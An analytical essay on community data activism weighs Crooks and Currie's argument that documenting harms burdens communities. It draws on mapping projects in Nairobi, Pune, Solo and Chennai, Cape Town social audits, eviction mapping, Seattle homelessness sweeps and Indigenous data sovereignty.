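*Numbers will not save us* (Crooks and Currie, 2021) opens with this interview and describes a double bind: communities struggle to get officials to listen without data, but producing it brings new burdens. Crooks and Currie argue that communities have to document harms the state already knows about, that the work takes time and causes distress, that outsiders with more money and training get most of the benefit, and that data collected for one purpose can serve another, including surveillance. One interview can't establish any of these claims, so each needs its own evidence. The argument also assumes that officials listen to data, and if they don't, communities have a simpler reason to stop counting.

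### Harms the state already knows about

Crooks and Currie write that for many people injustice is "an intimate fact of daily life," so they don't need to discover it. Officials sometimes admit that they know about it too. *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism* (Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta, 2025) describes a public meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area about a new study of evictions. A representative of the regional housing authority said that the problems were known, "but we need data to back it up." Tenants' groups that help with such a study are proving something that officials already believe.

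But one government office may not know what another knows. No federal agency could say how many people American police killed each year. Richard Heeks and Satyarupa Shekhar, whose research Crooks and Currie rely on, describe a district education officer who expected to find about 100 schools in Kibera, a large informal settlement in Nairobi. Local mappers found more than 330.

Residents don't always know the whole pattern either. A tenant knows about her own eviction but probably doesn't know that the same buyer has emptied five other buildings. The claim is therefore strongest when officials have the facts but lack the will to act, and weakest when nobody has put the scattered cases together.

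### Time and distress

There is better evidence that counting burdens communities. Several databases of police killings closed after a few years, and the people who track feminicides often work unpaid in the evening. In the mapping projects that Heeks and Shekhar studied, many poor residents stayed away because they would have lost pay for the time they spent mapping. Crooks and Currie add that governments have left community groups to take over public services, so collecting data adds to the work these groups already do.

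Counting can also take over a group's attention. Andrus and colleagues quote Sarah Hamid of the Carceral Tech Resistance Network, whose members became obsessed with filling the blank cells in a spreadsheet. After a week they asked why completing it mattered so much.

These burdens are more a reason to count less, or to share the expense, than to stop. Universities that use a community's database could help pay for its upkeep, which would address one of Manuela's complaints. Money would not relieve the trauma she describes, because someone still has to read how each person died, even if software can spare them some irrelevant reading.

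### Four maps of poor neighbourhoods

Heeks and Shekhar compared four projects, begun between 2006 and 2010, that mapped cities in Kenya, India and Indonesia. Official data on informal settlements were missing, out of date or closed to the public, and the organisers hoped that better maps would bring these areas more services.

| City | What the project mapped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | Schools, clinics and other services in Kibera | Schools received more government help, but most went to the quarter that the government ran |
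| Pune | Needs across the city, to guide its budget | Local politicians undid a budget based on need; slums had 40% of the population, and slum improvement got 10% of the money |
| Solo | Conditions in every neighbourhood | The maps became part of official budget meetings, where richer residents dominated, and spending favoured the least poor areas |
| Chennai | Homeless people, slum services, toilets and waste-pickers' work | The city built 15 homeless shelters where the data showed a need for 75 |

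Residents collected the data only in Nairobi. Elsewhere, students or outside staff did it, and professionals usually produced the maps. The organisations in charge gained skills and contacts and typically kept control of the underlying data. Heeks and Shekhar concluded that the communities had benefited but that outsiders and wealthier residents had benefited more. A community can gain and still fall further behind. If a poor district's budget rises from 10 to 12 and a rich district's from 100 to 130, the poor district has a fifth more money, but the rich district's budget has gone from ten times as large to almost eleven times.

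Crooks and Currie say the comparison demonstrates that the projects worsened the inequality they were meant to address. This is a stronger claim than Heeks and Shekhar made in the original study. They wrote that relative inequality had "likely" grown, and regretted that so much of their evidence was anecdotes and claims. Their evidence came from nine interviews with senior people from the organisations behind the projects, documents and earlier research. Shekhar worked for the group that had taken over the Chennai project. People in this position have reason to praise their own work, so their accounts of disappointing results are fairly credible. But nobody knows what the four cities would have done without the maps. Fifteen shelters is far fewer than 75, but without the maps there might have been none.

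### Visible to the wrong people

In Kibera, the operators of some schools and pharmacies declined to be mapped because they worked informally, or in some cases sold stolen medicines, and feared that the authorities would shut them down. Residents of some settlements in Chennai refused because they thought attention would bring eviction.

Organisers shared these fears and chose not to collect some information. The Chennai team recorded the problems of waste-pickers but not where they worked or their legal status. The Nairobi team collected no data on demolitions and evictions, because publishing it might have led to protests that the authorities would put down by force. This was prudent, but the maps therefore omitted the information most damaging to the government.

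Heeks and Shekhar found little direct evidence that anyone had used the maps against residents. Chicago's list of people at risk of being shot is a clearer case of data being put to a different use, because detectives apparently treated it as a list of suspects. The danger depends on whom the data describe and how precisely. The home address of a living person without papers is far more useful to police than the name of someone they have already killed, so Manuela's insistence on names doesn't contradict the Chennai team's decision to leave out locations.

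### Cape Town, the Bay Area and Seattle

Andrus and colleagues discuss a less visible harm, that activists who argue with data may start to neglect what they know from experience, testimony and talking to one another. In autumn 2022, Seattle's mayor wanted to pay for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system with a poor record in other cities. At a panel that Andrus attended, community leaders explained why nobody should trust the data from such systems. Later, one of them said that "the data doesn't lie" and urged the city to fund a community plan instead, on the grounds that it was thoroughly researched.

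The speaker may have been right about both, since people can distrust one set of figures for good reasons and trust another that they have checked. But the slogan is flawed, because it could be used to defend ShotSpotter's accuracy figures just as well as the community's research.

In South Africa, activists held "social audits" of public services, mostly between 2014 and 2019. They requested official records to find out what a service was supposed to provide, and residents then inspected what was there. The Social Justice Coalition led the first audit, of sanitation in Khayelitsha, a township near Cape Town. City officials took the report as an attack and denied its findings. They responded to a second audit in much the same way, so the organisers planned a third that would be too rigorous to dismiss.

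They had three days to collect and analyse the data before a public meeting with elected officials. Participants suggested political reasons for the bad services, but these were hard to support with the available data, and the organisers largely forgot them until the formal analysis was over. One organiser, Rossouw, later wrote that they had perhaps valued the data too much and the residents' own accounts too little. A guide from nine non-profit organisations now warns activists about a "Data Trap", because officials determined to reject a finding will do so however much evidence they are given.

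Cape Town's audits are good evidence that better methods are unlikely to win over hostile officials. They don't show that testimony would have worked, since officials who deny survey findings can also deny personal accounts. The audits did help the people who carried them out, who learned by talking to residents in other areas that the failures were systematic. One activist told a researcher that having scientific evidence on their side gave them a lot of confidence.

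The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, founded in San Francisco in 2013, changed its methods sooner. Its first map, made with Tenants Together, covered evictions under California's Ellis Act, which allows landlords who are leaving the rental business to evict their tenants. The legislature had longtime landlords in mind, but the project combined records from 1997 to 2013 and showed that speculators carried out most of these evictions. They bought old buildings, invoked the act within a few years and sold the flats, and many did so repeatedly.

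The mappers came to feel that points on a map left out what eviction was like, so they recorded long interviews with people who had lost their homes or fought to keep them, and mapped these too. They also helped build EvictorBook, a website where tenants can enter their address and see their landlord's other properties and past evictions. This avoids most of the double bind. Landlords often hide what they own, so tenants could hardly have found this information alone. They can use it to organise with the landlord's other tenants, whether or not any official is interested. The website also exposes landlords, who can usually bear exposure better than their tenants can.

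### Contesting a dashboard without numbers

Since 2022, Seattle has published an online dashboard about homelessness, with figures for shelter offers, camp closures and pounds of debris removed. Stop the Sweeps, a local group, collects no rival data. Its members go to camps that the city is about to clear, help people move their belongings, and post what they see.

Their posts cast doubt on each of the city's terms. An offer of shelter may be a bed in a crowded hall, or may come on the day of the clearance, when people who accept it lose whatever they can't carry. Some people get no offer. "Debris" includes tents and, in one photographed case, a disabled person's mobility aid. A "closed" camp often means the same people are sleeping a few streets away. For the second quarter of 2023, the dashboard gave 2,628 visits and "1,631,455 million pounds" of debris, presumably a misprint for 1.6 million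 pounds. That would be about 620 pounds a visit, but the figures don't show how much of it was rubbish.

Andrus and colleagues call this generative refusal, meaning that the group declines to argue in the city's terms and offers a different description of the problem. They concede that they found no post that mentions the dashboard, so it is their own interpretation that the group is answering it. They also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A photograph can prove that workers threw away one mobility aid but not how often this happens, and a city can call any single case an exception. A count of how many people received an offer they could accept would be a stronger reply. But volunteers would have to do the counting during the few hours when people need help packing, and they could reasonably think that packing matters more.

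### The master's tools

Some critics go further and argue that statistics cannot free the people whom authorities have used them to control. Crooks and Currie take their epigraph from the poet Audre Lorde: "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house." Lorde said this in 1979 at a feminist conference that had almost no place for Black or lesbian women. She was not speaking about statistics, but others have applied her idea to them. Crooks and Currie cite the historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad, who has shown how crime figures helped to define Black Americans as a danger after slavery, and infer that tools so often used to justify oppression cannot ultimately serve liberation.

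The history is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a technique's origin doesn't determine what it can show. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced regression, the method that Jeffrey Fagan used against New York's police. Lorde's own claim is harder to refute, because she granted that such tools might let people "temporarily" win and denied only that they bring genuine change.

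The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, takes a similar position on police technology. In a 2018 report on crime forecasting, it called for "dismantling" the practice. In this view, an audit that removes bias from a forecast does harm because it gives police a more respectable way to control the same neighbourhoods. The police dropped PredPol in 2020, citing its cost during the pandemic, so it's hard to say how much the coalition's campaign contributed. The coalition seems to object mainly to data that expose residents to the police, not to all data. In 2023 it used records released by the city to put photographs of more than 9,000 officers on a searchable website.

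People can also refuse to supply data. Abazajian, in *Building Community Power to Take Back Our Data*, proposes "data strikes", in which residents stop answering officials' yearly surveys about hunger or housing until conditions improve. Milan describes activists who ran internet servers and refused to keep the records of their users' traffic that a 2006 European law required. Their refusal had an immediate effect because it left no records to seize. The EU's highest court struck the law down in 2014.

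A data strike works only if the other side needs the data and can't get them elsewhere. Advertisers may need them, but a government that would rather not hear about hunger may welcome the lack of data. In the United States, people who don't answer the census can also reduce their area's political representation and public funding. Refusal offers the least protection from the most harmful data, such as arrest records, because nobody can decline to appear in them.

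### Control by the community

Indigenous peoples have developed another approach, called Indigenous data sovereignty. Under it, a people has the right to govern data about its members, lands and resources, including who collects the data, who sees them and how they are used. First Nations in Canada set out one version, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), in 1998. Under such rules, a health researcher typically first asks the community's own authority for permission. The two agree on the questions and the permitted uses, and the community has a say in how the results are presented.

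The choice of questions matters as much as who holds the data. The Aboriginal sociologist Maggie Walter, whose work Abazajian describes, found that official statistics on Aboriginal Australians focus on difference, disparity, disadvantage, dysfunction and deprivation. Even if all the figures are accurate, a government learns from them only what is wrong with people. A community that sets the questions can also ask what it wants to protect, or how well the government's services work.

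Some Indigenous scholars are wary even of data sovereignty if its purpose is to impress the state. Laura Harjo, Glen Coulthard and Leanne Betasamosake Simpson, whom Andrus and colleagues discuss, argue against seeking recognition on a colonial government's terms. They want communities to focus on governing themselves by their own knowledge. Data sovereignty is compatible with that aim, because a nation can collect figures for its own decisions without sharing them.

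Community control deals well with two parts of the double bind. Outsiders can't take the data without giving something back, and a community can forbid uses it fears. But community control doesn't reduce the work, and probably adds to it, since someone has to manage permissions. It also needs secure funding. After the Native Women's Association of Canada lost its government grant, the police produced the leading count.

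Community control of data is harder to arrange in a city neighbourhood, which, unlike a First Nation, usually has neither members nor a government that can speak for them. Abazajian suggests neighbourhood data boards or similar cooperatives, but tenants, landlords and shopkeepers could disagree about nearly everything such a board decides. Keeping records private also makes a community's findings harder to prove. The Deportation Data Project publishes its records so that opponents can check its calculations. A community could instead let a few trusted outsiders check its data privately, although a hostile official might not accept their word.

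### Counting to mobilise people

Didier and Bruno reply that people who give up numbers leave them to the powerful. Their point is right but limited, because they had French professionals and writers in mind, and the people they admire were well equipped to use statistics. Pierre Bourdieu had known official statisticians since the 1950s, and taught at the school that trains them in the year *Les Héritiers* came out. Taking up numbers is a much heavier burden for the people Crooks and Currie are concerned with. One group's refusal also doesn't leave numbers to the powerful alone, since other groups can still count. Stop the Sweeps can leave counting to a university or a newspaper and still quote the result.

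Crooks and Currie don't recommend refusal either. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy depends on open conflict between opponents and that the search for rational agreement tends to hide who has power. They conclude that organisers should use data to stir people to act together, without expecting it to persuade officials. They call this "agonistic" data practice, from the Greek word for a contest. One of their examples is the slogan "We are the 99 percent", from which listeners learn both a fact about inequality and which side they are on. Another is the climate clocks that activists have projected onto buildings in Montreal and Edinburgh, more to alarm people than to inform them.

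Their fullest example is a list of people killed by police in Los Angeles. According to Youth Justice Coalition's *Don't Shoot to Kill* (2014), the group merged two lists kept by its volunteers and organisers, checked them against the coroner's records and added details from the press. Alongside the date, place and demographic details of each death, it printed what relatives and witnesses said. The entry for James Davis records that he was shot once in the back, and that several witnesses said he had dropped a gun and surrendered. In the same entry, the group disputes the police description of the crowd that gathered afterwards as an "angry mob".

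According to Youth Justice Coalition, the list was also meant to remember each person, find out who was most affected, and learn how to save lives. The report also included a search for suspicious patterns and a comparison of Los Angeles with other places, which are conventional kinds of evidence. So the same list can move neighbours and inform a court. Crooks and Currie allow for this, because they count it as agonistic when a community takes statistics to court to force officials to act. This fits the cases in which numbers worked best, such as France Télécom and New York's stops, where a judge could impose a decision that the institution had not been persuaded to make.

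Mobilising people still leaves most of the burdens in the double bind. Someone has to read the coroner's files, and others can misuse the result. Crooks and Currie present their idea as a research agenda and don't test whether such data bring more people to meetings or win more campaigns. Their advice also works for any cause, and they note that right-wing populists practise an extreme form of this politics. Organisers who care only about the response a figure gets have less reason to check it. The Youth Justice Coalition did check its figures, which gave the police less to attack and was fairer to the families.

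### Facts and aims

Better research could narrow some of these disagreements. Emails and internal reports would show whether officials knew about a harm before a community documented it. Funders could track who uses a community's data and what they gain from it. The most useful study would compare campaigns that relied on data with similar ones that relied on testimony, because neither Cape Town nor Seattle provides that comparison.

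If such a study found that campaigns with data were twice as likely to change how police behave, Didier and Bruno would have a strong argument for counting. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition could accept the finding and still object, because it wants to take powers away from the police, not improve how they use them. Two people can agree that a map led to some shelters in a slum and careers for outsiders, and disagree about whether that is a fair exchange. An Indigenous nation's claim to control its data rests on its right to govern itself, so the claim would hold even if outside statisticians produced more accurate figures.

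Lorde's phrase "genuine change" combines a question of fact with a question of values. New York's recorded police stops fell by more than 90% between 2011 and 2014, but police there were still making unlawful stops in 2025. Whether the fall was genuine change depends on whether the goal was fewer stops or a different police force.
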